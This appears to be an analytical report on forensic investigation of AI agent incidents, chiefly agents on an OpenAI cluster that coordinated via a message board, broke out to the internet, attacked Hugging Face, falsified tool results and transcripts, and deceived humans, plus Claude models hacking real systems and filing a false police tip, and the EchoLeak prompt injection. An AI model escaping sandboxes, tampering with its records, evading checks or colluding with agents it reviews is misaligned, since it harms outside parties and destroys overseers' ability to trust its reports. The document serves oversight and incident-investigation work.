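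Wijk and colleagues estimated the times themselves from moments when an agent had learned the real time, for instance by running a command that prints the date or receiving a web page stamped with the current time. (The agents often had access to such pages only because they had broken out to the internet.) A script collected these moments and threw out any that contradicted the order of the transcript or its start and end times.

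The investigators then spread the actions between two known times evenly, a method called linear interpolation. If message *a* occurred at time *t*ₐ and message *b* at time *t*ᵦ, they estimated the time of a message *m* in between as

*t*ₘ = *t*ₐ + (*m* − *a*) / (*b* − *a*) × (*t*ᵦ − *t*ₐ).

Suppose message 200 came at 10:00 and message 260 at 10:30. Message 220 is a third of the way along, so its estimated time is 10:10. The method assumes every message takes equally long. If the agent spent the first 25 minutes waiting for one slow command, message 220 came at about 10:27, and the estimate is 17 minutes too early. For messages before the first known time or after the last, the investigators extended the pattern of nearby times if it was regular enough. Otherwise, they used the transcript's approximate start or end time.

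To test the method, they hid one known time, estimated it from its neighbours and compared the two. They did this about 139,000 times. The median error was 12 seconds, 90% of errors were no more than about a minute, and 99.8% were within five minutes. The largest error was about nine hours.

These figures somewhat overstate the method's accuracy. Known times tend to cluster, so most of the hidden ones had close neighbours, and the test covered only cases with a known time on each side. It included hardly any cases from the long stretches without known times, where errors are most likely. OpenAI provided a better check by retrieving the exact times of 20 actions. The investigators had already located ten of these times, which were right to within a few seconds, and had interpolated the other ten, which were right to within a few minutes. Ten interpolated times is a small sample, though. If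 a quarter of all interpolated times were badly wrong, there would still be about a 1 in 18 chance that a random sample of ten included none of them.

The estimated times are accurate enough to chart activity by the hour, but not always to determine which agent did something first. For example, at least three agents seem to have faked a tool result before the agent whose method later spread. Wijk and colleagues could not tell whether the other agents had overlooked these earlier successes or the estimated times were wrong. OpenAI could look up 20 exact times, so at least some had evidently been recorded. Storing a time with each action would have taken almost no effort and spared the investigators work on two of their three visits.

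### Products that the public uses

OpenAI's transcripts came from its own tests, so no customer's privacy was at stake. An agent used by the public reads people's email, calendars and bank statements, including messages from people who never agreed to use it. Ezell and colleagues describe EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in 2025 in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An attacker could email hidden instructions that made the assistant reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. An outsider cannot tell from what Microsoft published whether the model mistook the hidden instructions for a genuine request, or recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. An investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the chain of thought to find out, and in a real attack those would contain somebody's private correspondence.

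Developers limit how long they keep such material. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a breach of its rules. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. The earliest of Anthropic's three incidents was months old when the company found it. If it had happened in a customer's conversation under the 30-day default, Anthropic would have deleted the evidence before anyone looked for it.

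Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it when an investigation needs more time. The default would be longer for agents that can spend money or that handle dangerous information. Published incident reports could contain redacted logs, while investigators could request the full ones. This is a sensible compromise, but an extension only helps if somebody suspects an incident before the default period ends. A thorough investigation may be impossible when a customer has opted out of storage altogether. Ezell and colleagues accept this and propose strict conditions on who can opt out.

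Deployed products also change often. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, which then began to flatter users excessively. OpenAI suspected that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had combined to cause the problem. To check this, an investigator would need both versions of the model and a list of the changes. The model's version number may not be enough, because editing the system prompt can also change a product's behavior. In May 2025, xAI's Grok chatbot started bringing up a claimed "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations after somebody modified its system prompt.

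Few companies are required to keep these records and models. A 2025 draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI would have had developers report the chain of events behind a serious incident "as far as it is reconstructable", so a developer that had kept no records could have reported very little. Insurers may have more influence. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers encourage or require structured forensic reports before they settle major claims. An insured business would then have a reason to keep its logs. It would also need its model supplier to keep records, since three suppliers account for over 80% of deployments and the businesses using their models rarely hold the models' records.

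### What to keep, and why

The table combines Ezell and colleagues' recommendations with what was missing, or nearly missing, in the Hugging Face case. Storage cost is a weak reason to discard transcripts. At ten million tokens each (a token is a word or part of one), 1,300 transcripts would take up roughly 50 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. File-system snapshots and model weights take far more space, so developers may have to choose which of those to keep. They should store everything they keep where the agents cannot alter it.

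| Keep | Reason |
|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs of the model and of every component around it | To tell whether the model ignored a warning or never received it |
| The full chain of thought | To help separate misalignment from mistake when the actions are identical |
| The exact time of every action, stored with the action | To establish which agent acted first and who copied whom |
| Identifiers for each run, agent and model version | To trace a message or a command to the agent behind it |
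| File-system snapshots from the start of a run and before irreversible actions | To restart the agent in the situation it actually faced |
| Replies from outside services | To stand in for services that have since changed or that nobody should attack again |
| The contents of shared services, copied before any repair | To preserve messages and files that agents left outside their own transcripts |
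| The weights of every model version used, including internal prototypes, and an isolated place to run them | To test explanations on the model that acted, not on a relative |
| System prompts, settings, permissions and scaffolding code, with dated changes | To find out whether a recent change caused the behaviour and who else it affects |
| Records of training tasks, feedback and rewards | To look for earlier cases in which training rewarded the same behaviour |
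| For public products, logs for a fixed period, with a way to suspend deletion | To protect users' privacy without losing the evidence once somebody suspects an incident |

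## Checking that the evidence is complete and unaltered

Even a developer that has kept good records decides which ones to hand over, so investigators have to work out what is missing. They need to check the data's completeness, meaning how much of the relevant activity it contains, and its integrity, meaning whether anyone, including the agents, has altered the records since the events. Investigators can't settle either question by trusting the developer, because its staff may not know the answers.

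### How an honest selection can mislead

Suppose 1,000 agents share a message board and 300 of them attack a company. The developer wants to help and isn't trying to hide anything, so it gives investigators every transcript that mentions the company by name. These come from 280 of the attackers and from 20 agents that discussed the attack but did not join it. The investigators read all 300 and conclude that 93% of the agents took part, when the true figure is 30%. They also learn almost nothing about the 700 agents that did not take part.

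OpenAI's first selection of transcripts, a search for signs of the intrusion, had a similar weakness. The search terms came from what its staff already knew about the attack, so the search could easily miss an agent that had contributed in a way they hadn't noticed. The size of the selection is also hard to explain from outside. According to Wijk and colleagues, the terms included the message board's address, which later matched 1,196 transcripts on its own, yet the first selection contained only about 285. OpenAI presumably combined the terms or searched only some of the runs, but the published description does not explain the difference.

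For the third visit, OpenAI searched only for the board's address and found 1,074 transcripts from HPIM and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. This search still misses some things, such as other models, other evaluations, and any agent whose only contact with the board was in a missing part of its transcript. But anyone can list those gaps in advance, and a second person can rerun the search and check the count. Because the search picked out transcripts regardless of whether the agent did anything wrong, the investigators could use the results to estimate what share of the agents on the board had joined the attack.

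OpenAI had filtered the board data too. The full copy held about 20 million entries, but the investigators received only the 1.2 million that began with "zz", the prefix agents gave their messages. To check that the filter had not removed anything important, they worked with an OpenAI researcher to examine the other 18.8 million, partly through a random sample. Most of these entries seemed to come from attempts to cheat on hacking tasks, but they did not look like deliberate communication.

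### Tracing messages to their authors

A selection rule defines what the data should contain. To test whether the data does contain it, investigators need a second, separately made record of the same events. The message board served this purpose. Some agent must have written each message, so if the transcripts are complete, every message on the board should also appear in one of them, at the point where the agent posted it.

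The investigators first tried this on their second visit. They drew 100 messages at random, leaving out files, and had an analysis agent (an AI agent that reads evidence for investigators) look for the author of each one in the 285 transcripts. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the agent found who wrote three of them. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and found who wrote six of the same 15.

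OpenAI also repeated the test on a larger scale. It drew 2,000 messages, kept about 300 that were very clearly about the attack, and was able to trace 25% of those. The search missed some matches, so the true share was probably a little higher. OpenAI's overall estimate was roughly 30%.

On the third visit, with about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators drew a new sample of 100 messages from 7 to 13 July. They told the analysis agent to search exhaustively and to try other methods when the first one failed. It found the exact action behind 93 messages. For the rest, the investigators' table gives these results:

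- Three messages had a likely author, but the author's transcript ended before the message appeared, by between half an hour and three and a half hours.
- Two clearly came from one agent during work that was lost when its container, the closed-off environment it ran in, was reset.
- One had a likely author, but the analysis agent could not find the action that wrote it.
- One probably came from a script that an agent had written.
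- One had no author that the analysis agent could find.

A reset also returned the agent's memory to an earlier state, but its messages stayed on the board. The agent whose two messages were lost wrote in its chain of thought that it saw messages from itself that it did not remember sending.

These figures add up to 101, but the sample contained 100 messages. Wijk and colleagues write in their text that they matched six further messages to an agent in their data, but their table lists seven. They probably counted one of the three late messages again in the row for scripts, since a footnote describes it as the output of a background script. Counting it once gives 93 + 6 + 1 = 100, which agrees with the text.

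### How much a sample of 100 can establish

A random sample can be unrepresentative by chance. A 95% confidence interval allows for this by giving a range for the true share. If investigators trace *k* of *n* sampled messages, the lower limit of the exact interval is the true share at which they would have had a 2.5% chance of tracing *k* or more. The upper limit is the true share at which they would have had a 2.5% chance of tracing *k* or fewer.

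For 99 out of 100, the lower limit is the value of *p* that solves

*p*¹⁰⁰ + 100 × *p*⁹⁹ × (1 − *p*) = 0.025.

The first term is the chance of tracing all 100 messages, and the second is the chance of tracing exactly 99. The solution is about 0.946. The upper limit solves 1 − *p*¹⁰⁰ = 0.025, which gives about 0.9997. The same method gives the other intervals in this table.

| Test | Messages traced | Share | 95% exact interval |
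|---|---|---|---|
| Second visit, attack messages, investigators' search | 3 of 15 | 20% | 4% to 48% |
| The same messages, OpenAI's search | 6 of 15 | 40% | 16% to 68% |
| OpenAI's larger sample of attack messages | about 75 of 300 | 25% | 20% to 30% |
| Third visit, traced to the exact action | 93 of 100 | 93% | 86% to 97% |
| Third visit, traced at least to an agent | 99 of 100 | 99% | 94.6% to nearly 100% |

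With three messages out of 15, the investigators could only just conclude that they had less than half of the attack activity. After OpenAI found three more authors, the upper limit rose to 68%, so they could no longer be confident of that. OpenAI's sample of 300 settled the question. The first test was still worth doing because it was quick and gave OpenAI a specific reason to look again.

The change from three to six also shows that these intervals account for chance in drawing the sample but not for matches that the search misses. OpenAI searched the same transcripts for the same 15 messages and got twice the result.

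Wijk and colleagues conclude from the final test that the agents in their dataset were responsible for "well over 95%" of the relevant activity on the board. The central estimate supports this, but the sample alone does not quite rule out 95%, and some of the matches were only likely. Counting only the 93 exact matches and the two messages that clearly came from a known agent gives 95 out of 100, with an interval from about 89% to 98%. Even the lowest of these figures is far higher than the 30% of early August.

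An agent's transcripts may not include everything it did. The investigators believe they had a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. The rest was missing because resets had erased some stretches and some transcripts broke off early. They checked this with a separate estimate, based on how often resets happened and how long the lost stretches were. The calculation first gave a loss of 7.5% of the agents' running time, which they lowered to 3% or 4% of activity for reasons that OpenAI redacted. Readers can see that the two methods roughly agree, but they can't check the correction.

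### What message tracing cannot detect

The test counts messages, so agents that posted a lot affect the result most. Suppose the transcripts were missing for 100 agents that had each posted five messages. Those 500 messages would be 0.8% of the roughly 63,000 that were not files, and a random sample of 100 messages would include none of them about 45% of the time. Investigators could then report nearly perfect coverage while missing the transcripts of 100 agents, any of which might have done something serious.

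An agent that only read the board would not appear in the sample. The search for the board's address should have picked up such an agent, but message tracing cannot confirm that it did. The sample also left out files, which agents used to share programs and longer notes.

Besides the main board, agents communicated in other parts of the package store, on an outside service and through datasets on Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication within the store. The investigators found this consistent with what they had seen but did not examine it carefully. Their transcript searches suggested that the other channels carried only a small minority of the relevant communication. These searches are weaker evidence than the tracing test, because they cannot show which channels an agent used if the investigators lack its transcript.

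Both records came from OpenAI, but hiding an agent from this kind of test would still be hard. Someone would have had to remove its transcript, its messages on the board and other agents' replies to it, as well as any trace of those messages in the transcripts of agents that had read them. The test therefore protects well against careless selection and fairly well against deliberate concealment.

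### Searching for incidents that nobody has reported

In the Hugging Face case, everyone knew that an attack had taken place. A developer trying to find out whether its models have done anything similar has a harder task, because it has no message board to check its results against. Anthropic's searches in 2026 show how easily the first answer can be incomplete.

Anthropic's July review, which found three incidents, covered the 141,006 evaluation runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly, so it relied on an AI agent to search them. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while preparing transcripts to share with METR. The missing set contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into real systems in January, three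 months before the earliest case Anthropic had reported.

The list of runs to search was incomplete. A more careful reading of the 141,006 runs would not have found the fourth incident, because it was not among them. The omission was discovered only during a different task, assembling a full set of records for an outsider.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including those from training environments, subagents (agents that other agents start) and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. It first looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

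The search found all four incidents again, which is encouraging but only weak evidence of its recall, the share of true cases it finds. The exact confidence interval for four out of four runs from 40% to 100%. Even that is generous, because the four were not a random sample of possible incidents. All came from evaluations built by the same partner, and Anthropic knew about them when it designed the search.

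Random checks of the unflagged transcripts would not help much either. If Anthropic read 30,000 of them and found no incidents, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 10,000 contained one. Up to about 47,000 of the 472 million unflagged transcripts could therefore still contain an incident. A better test would be to plant altered copies of known incidents among the transcripts and count how many the search finds, although this would reveal little about kinds of incident nobody has thought of.

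Irregular, the company that built the evaluations, describes a similar problem in *Addressing Recent Incidents*. Incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Hacking tests are also full of intentional attacks, so ordinary security tools flag nearly everything. Investigators have to know which targets belonged to the exercise before they can interpret a log entry.

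Small routine samples are also a poor safeguard against rare incidents. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had monitored some high-risk evaluations but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. If 1 run in 10,000 contains an incident, a random sample of 1,000 runs has about a 10% chance of including one. For a 95% chance, the developer would need to review about 30,000 runs in full.

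Irregular also found that one of its evaluations, which used a fictional company name that matched a real domain, had caused the same problem for several of its customers. No single developer could see that the problem was shared, because each could search only its own models' transcripts. Investigators should ask for the testing firm's records as well as the developer's, because a firm that runs tests for several developers is well placed to notice when one faulty test has affected them all.

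Anthropic disclosed more cases on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. They also used link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool for fetching webpages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had identified "to date" had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the earlier incidents.

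The case that attracted most attention was a false tip to the police. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. On 18 July, the model submitted a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, suggesting it might have information about one of them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which cites TechCrunch, Anthropic discovered this on 28 September, 72 days later. The police say they heard about it on 7 October, while Anthropic says it was 8 October. The police called the "two-month delay" unacceptable.

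Anthropic's September statement covered only cases of similar or greater severity, so none of this contradicts it, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean that nothing was left to find. A search for unexpected internet access is also a poor way to find a false police tip, because the task deliberately sent the model to live webpages. A developer that reports searching its records should therefore specify which records it searched, what it was looking for and how serious a case had to be to count.

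### Whether anyone has altered the records

A complete set of records can still be wrong. About 7% of the Hugging Face transcripts contained small falsified entries. The investigators looked for larger or subtler falsifications and found none, but could not rule them out. Several checks can help, each with a different problem.

Independent logs, kept on systems that neither the agent nor the developer controls, are the strongest check on whether an event took place. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the Philadelphia police found the tip in their own website's records after Anthropic contacted them. They could confirm that the site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to officers. Their log also recorded that it was submitted at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, so nobody has to rely on Anthropic's records for these facts. Similarly, Hugging Face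 reported that it cut off the attackers on 13 July, and the agents' transcripts show them losing access at that time.

An outside system's log records only what reached that system, and nothing about the agent's reasons. Someone also has to know to check it. The police, for example, did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them.

Copying a record early leaves less time for anyone to change it. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a week after the period under investigation ended. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to the computing cluster that ran the board, which would have made it fairly easy to edit or delete messages. In the transcripts they had, the investigators saw agents try to do this but never succeed. They had no transcripts from the later days, so they couldn't rule out significant changes to the board, but they judged them unlikely.

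By 13 July OpenAI knew that agents had misused the package store, and had rebuilt it a week earlier for that reason, but it had not yet discovered the attack on Hugging Face. An automatic daily copy, kept where agents could not reach it, would have preserved the board without anyone having to notice the attack. Such a copy proves only what the record contained when the system made it, so it would include any earlier alterations.

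A cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from a file, can show that a copy has stayed the same. Changing a single comma produces a completely different hash, and with a sound hash function nobody can feasibly make a second file with the same one. A developer could hash each transcript as soon as the run ends and send the hashes to an outside evaluator, which would learn nothing about the contents. If there were an investigation later, the evaluator would hash the files it received and compare the results with the hashes it already had.

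If a file's hash matches the one the developer first recorded, that proves nobody has changed the file since then. A hash on the developer's list without a matching file means that a transcript is missing. But if an agent falsified a result before the system recorded it, the hash will still match. Only a second source, such as a network log from outside the sandbox, could expose the falsification.

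Some of the agents themselves adopted a related method on 13 July, when they began to sign messages cryptographically after cases of mistaken identity on the board. At least 19 agents shared the keys needed to check their signatures, and together they signed 429 messages by the end of that day. A valid signature shows that whoever held the agent's private key signed that exact text. Investigators therefore have unusually good evidence that nobody edited those messages, though the signatures do not show whether anybody deleted other messages.

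When investigators have no technical way to check the evidence, they depend on the developer's attestation, a formal statement that something is true. OpenAI attested that the transcripts it provided were unredacted, and the investigators noticed nothing to suggest otherwise. It also attested that the investigators were not missing any critical steps between 26 June and 6 July, but they saw only one transcript from that period and had no way to test the claim.

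An attestation puts the company's reputation behind a specific claim, which makes a deliberate lie riskier, but it can't make the company better informed. In July, Anthropic evidently believed that its list of 141,006 runs was complete, so a formal attestation to that would have been honest but wrong.

Investigators can make an attestation more useful by testing a random part of it. Wijk and colleagues checked their estimated times against 20 exact ones from OpenAI, and they could test integrity in a similar way, by picking 20 passages at random from the transcripts and watching the developer retrieve the originals from storage. If somebody had altered 10% of the passages after the system stored them, the investigators would have an 88% chance of catching at least one, but only an 18% chance if 1% had been altered. A check of this size can therefore detect widespread tampering but would probably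 miss a few edits.

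## Using AI systems to read the evidence

The Hugging Face investigators had six days with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. OpenAI redacted the exact lengths. If the average was ten million tokens, or about 7.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 500 hours to read one transcript and more than 300 working years to read them all.

Wijk and colleagues therefore left most of the reading to analysis agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents often directed large groups of other agents. OpenAI provided the model for free, and Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of it, or roughly $300 per transcript. In *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, Perrigo (2026) called this a paradox because people may have to rely on AI to investigate increasingly powerful AI.

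The investigators also needed a high limit on how many tokens they could process per minute. OpenAI set it at 40 million on the first visit, 180 million on the second and 400 million on the third. If the transcripts averaged ten million tokens each, reading the final set twelve times would take about 65 hours at the first limit, longer than a two-day visit, and six and a half hours at the last. OpenAI also had to switch off its filters for hacking-related requests, because they caused problems with transcripts full of hacking.

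### How the sweeps worked

The main method was the classifier sweep, in which a model checks every transcript for one kind of behaviour. After the small samples of the first visit, the investigators developed eight full sweeps on the second and added four on the third, so the final round had twelve. Each one went through the same steps:

1. GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript one context window at a time (a context window is the stretch of text a model can take in at once). It listed the entries that best showed the behaviour, if there were any.
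2. For each entry it explained what was happening, chose a subcategory where one applied, and rated the entry's importance or interest from 1 to 5, with a reason for the rating.
3. An analysis agent read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others. It looked up some of the transcripts they came from, and sometimes told another agent to read a whole transcript and answer questions about it.
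4. The analysis agent wrote up how common and how important the behaviour was, with the most notable cases.
5. The investigators read these write-ups and selected passages from the transcripts. Analysis agents had picked out most of the passages, but some were random and others came from OpenAI's researchers.

The random selection in the third step came only from entries the sweep had listed, so it could reveal false alarms but not cases the sweep had missed.

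| What the sweep looked for | What came of it |
|---|---|
| Taking part in the attack on Hugging Face | Roughly 700 agents |
| Communication outside the main message board | Several other channels |
| Deleting or changing messages | Failed attempts, and one more channel that the previous sweep had missed |
| Hacking others on the way to Hugging Face | No major target besides OpenAI, on a quick reading |
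| Large joint projects | Little time to read or use the analysis |
| Team structures and coordination | Little time to read or use the analysis |
| Helping other agents for no clear benefit | Many examples |
| Deceiving humans | Some examples, such as innocent descriptions of malicious code |
| Evading security checks | Little time to read or use the analysis |
| Tampering with transcripts | Many attempts; follow-up found at least 96 transcripts with falsified tool calls |
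| Manipulating the chain of thought to fool the scorer | No evidence |
| Alerting humans | Ten hits, of which three to six were real |

The team had no time to absorb three of the sweeps. The one on security checks is probably the greatest loss, because OpenAI had agreed that the team would report on concealment. The team's examples of concealment came from the second visit, when it had only 285 transcripts.

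By the end, the limit on progress was how much people could read. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to understand and often didn't highlight the most important findings. A higher token limit would only have produced more pages that nobody had time to read.

### What the analysis agents got wrong

Some errors were plain failures of competence. An analysis agent left out a large amount of data while making an early figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another agent compared two sets of transcripts and reported differences that did not exist. The investigators also asked an agent to search all the transcripts for anything interesting. They checked its claims and rejected many of them, although it did find some real conflicts between agents.

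The model that sorted messages by project also could not reliably distinguish attempts to falsify transcripts from attempts to trick the scorer directly, so the investigators merged the two categories. They also built a database of messages from GPT-5.6 Sol's reading of the transcripts. It contained about 110,000 messages, far more than the board seems to have held. Many of the extra entries were probably messages that agents had tried and failed to post. The investigators could recognise the overcount because they could compare the database with the board itself, but they had no such check for most of the analysis.

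More worryingly, GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository, with the description "Temporary CI network diagnostics; do not merge". The analysis agent's account never made clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first account might have made the behaviour sound too concerning. It reasoned that other agents on the board had approved the submission and that, as far as the attacking agent knew, the repository's owner might have approved it too.

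Another agent had reasoned that a different way of loading its code would be "less suspicious". An analysis agent played this down, arguing that the agent it was reviewing was worried about an automatic filter and not a person. That may well be right, but an investigator who doesn't have time to read the surrounding transcript can't check it.

Sympathy of this kind is harder to correct than missing data because it pushes the findings in one direction, and running more sweeps with the same model will tend to repeat the bias. Wijk and colleagues suspect this sympathy made the agents' reasoning and deception look more innocent than they were. They also think the model may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were.

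The investigators believe that a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors. They also say that an investigation like this one would have been completely infeasible in six days without AI. Both claims seem right, and together they make it important to know how much the sweeps missed, but the investigators published no measured recall for any of the twelve sweeps.

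### How much AI readers miss

In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) measured recall on similar work. They used two models to search agents' transcripts for four kinds of flaw in the tests the agents were taking, then compared the results with human judgements. The last column counts a case as found if either model flagged it.

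| Flaw in the test | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Either model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent could get at the answer | 70% | 42% | 75% |
| The required answer format was unclear | 25% | 45% | 61% |
| The agent could pass by guessing | 93% | 44% | 93% |
| The agent's tools were broken | 74% | 17% | 78% |

These figures are rough. The 95% interval for the 17% runs from 0 to 46%, because human reviewers had confirmed few cases of broken tools. The reviewers could also see the models' verdicts while making their own, which may have made the models look better than they were.

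Mohl and colleagues suspect that the models did badly at spotting broken tools because they weren't told which failures the test's designers had intended. On a hacking benchmark, the models flagged almost every transcript for access to the answer, probably because looking for forbidden information is part of the task. Anyone who uses a model to search the records of a hacking incident therefore has to tell it what the agents were allowed to do.

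Recall also varies greatly with the subject. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026), humans recorded more than three times as many safety events in telecom conversations as either of two OpenAI models did. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for agents that keep a memory of earlier tasks. An older Claude model found 79 of the 83 responses that a human had labelled unsafe, but it also flagged 35 safe ones.

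The models in these three studies are all older than GPT-5.6 Sol, which may do better. But recall ranged from 17% to 95% across tasks and models, so evaluators shouldn't assume a recall figure for a new sweep without testing it.

### What an empty search is worth

Suppose a sweep has recall *r* and the transcripts contain *k* cases of the behaviour. The chance of missing any one case is 1 − *r*. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing every case is

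(1 − *r*)ᵏ.

A sweep with a recall of 0.7 has a 30% chance of missing any given case. If there are three cases, the chance of missing them all is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7%. An empty result from this sweep is therefore good evidence against three or more cases but poor evidence against a single case. The next table repeats this calculation for four recall figures from Mohl and colleagues' study. Its last column gives the smallest number of cases for which the chance of missing them all is below 5%.

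| Recall | Chance of missing 1 case | Chance of missing all of 3 | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 7% | 0.03% | 2 |
| 0.70 | 30% | 2.7% | 3 |
| 0.42 | 58% | 20% | 6 |
| 0.17 | 83% | 57% | 17 |

The 30% is the chance that the search finds nothing if one case exists. The chance that a case exists after an empty search also depends on what the investigators believed beforehand. If they thought one case and no case were equally likely, an empty search should lower the probability of a case from 50% to 0.5 × 0.3 / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1), or about 23%.

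Misses are often not independent, because a model tends to miss similar cases for the same reason. Suppose a sweep catches 90% of obvious cases and 30% of subtle ones, and two-thirds of cases are obvious. Its average recall is still 0.7. But if the agents copied a method from one another, all three cases will probably be of the same type. The sweep then misses three obvious cases 0.1% of the time and three subtle ones 34% of the time. On average it misses all three about 11.5% of the time, roughly four times the rate the simple formula gives. In the extreme case, where the model either recognises a method every time or never does, the chance of missing all three is 30%, the same as for a single case.

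The Hugging Face agents copied their methods for falsifying tool calls from one another. Even the sweep specifically for tampering missed several cases, including one by PHASEONE10841, the agent that started the board. Wijk and colleagues think the sweep missed these cases mainly because the falsification is complex and happens in background processes that are hard for GPT-5.6 Sol to follow. The sweep would miss cases that share this feature together, no matter how many there were.

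Low recall also makes counts too small. If the tampering sweep had a recall of 0.7, the 96 confirmed transcripts would imply about 137 in total, and the share of transcripts with falsified entries would rise from about 7% to between 10% and 11%. That calculation works because follow-up had already removed the false alarms. For raw counts, *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines what AI judges overlook in agents that handle transactions, points to a correction called the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

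true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1).

Specificity is the share of clean transcripts that the sweep leaves unflagged. If a sweep with a recall of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 12% of transcripts, the estimated true share is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.95 − 1), or about 10.8%. Both rates have to come from a test on comparable transcripts, or the correction may make the estimate worse.

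### A reader that had taken part

GPT-5.6 Sol had also run about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR's (2026) pre-release evaluation had already given reason to be careful with the model. METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested on the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

Wijk and colleagues say they cannot rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol lied or deliberately misled them in some of its analysis. They noticed no specific lies but are not confident that they would have caught any. They add that reading so many transcripts of agents cooperating might have made the model more inclined to collude.

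The recall arithmetic would be useless if a model deliberately left out the worst cases. Its recall for those cases would be zero, so it would miss all of them, however many there were. The model could still do well on a test that used ordinary examples.

The analysis agents' reports are some evidence against a general cover-up. They described hundreds of attackers, dozens of falsified transcripts and many agents that knew they were breaking the rules. A model trying to protect the agents would presumably have hidden more of this. But it could have reported all of it and left out a few worse cases, and the investigators had no good way to detect such omissions.

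A model can also be lenient towards its own work without intending to deceive. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to judge how risky or correct actions were. The models were more lenient when an action appeared as their own earlier turn in the conversation than when a user presented the same action in a new conversation. In one setting, this made a model five times more likely to approve code that had followed a malicious instruction. Simply telling a model that it had written the code had little effect.

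This probably doesn't explain much of GPT-5.6 Sol's sympathy, because most of the transcripts came from HPIM, and an analysis agent would normally receive a transcript as material to read, not as its own earlier turns. It seems more likely that the model adopted the agents' view after reading long stretches of their reasoning. If so, a model with no part in the incident could make the same mistake.

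### Checks that would make the reading more reliable

The most obvious remedy is to add a second model from another developer. It would have no connection with the agents under investigation, and it may miss different cases. We can roughly test the second point with figures from Mohl and colleagues. If their two models had missed cases independently, at least one would have flagged 83%, 59%, 96% and 78% of cases of the four flaws. In fact, at least one flagged 75%, 61%, 93% and 78%, so the misses overlapped only a little, as far as such small samples can show. Using both models also produced more false alarms, with 13% to 20% of clean transcripts wrongly flagged, compared with 3% to 16% for either model alone.

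A developer may refuse to send its agents' chains of thought to a competitor. OpenAI allowed the investigators to publish only 30 verbatim excerpts, so it would very likely have refused to send Anthropic 1,300 complete transcripts. An open-weight model, which anyone can download, could run on the developer's own machines, so no competitor would receive the transcripts. It might be less capable, but it would only need to flag passages for people to check. Wijk and colleagues do not say whether they asked to use another developer's model.

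Planting test cases would give investigators a rough estimate of the sweep's recall, which is far better than a guess. The same method would work for Anthropic's search of its own records. If investigators planted 30 falsified tool calls or deceptive messages and the sweep found 21, the estimated recall would be 70%, with a 95% interval from about 51% to 85%.

The test needs a control, as *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows with 400 runs of a simulated support desk. A small model that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of runs with four kinds of planted fault, but it flagged clean runs just as often, because those faults had not changed the reply. Mohammadi therefore recommends pairing each faulty run with its clean original and subtracting the flag rate for clean runs from the rate for faulty ones. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better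 than chance. The wording of a sweep's instructions can greatly affect this score. A model that saw every step scored 0.69 when asked only about the reply and 1.00 when told to check each step.

Planted cases test only for the kinds of miss that investigators thought of. To find other kinds, people have to read material the sweep did not flag. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) advises that they do this without seeing the model's verdict. At least two people should judge anything subjective, because their disagreements show how clear the category is. The sweep for agents that considered alerting humans had ten hits, and the investigators could say only that between three and six were real. Some of the uncertainty in such a count comes from how the category is defined, and a better model would not remove it.

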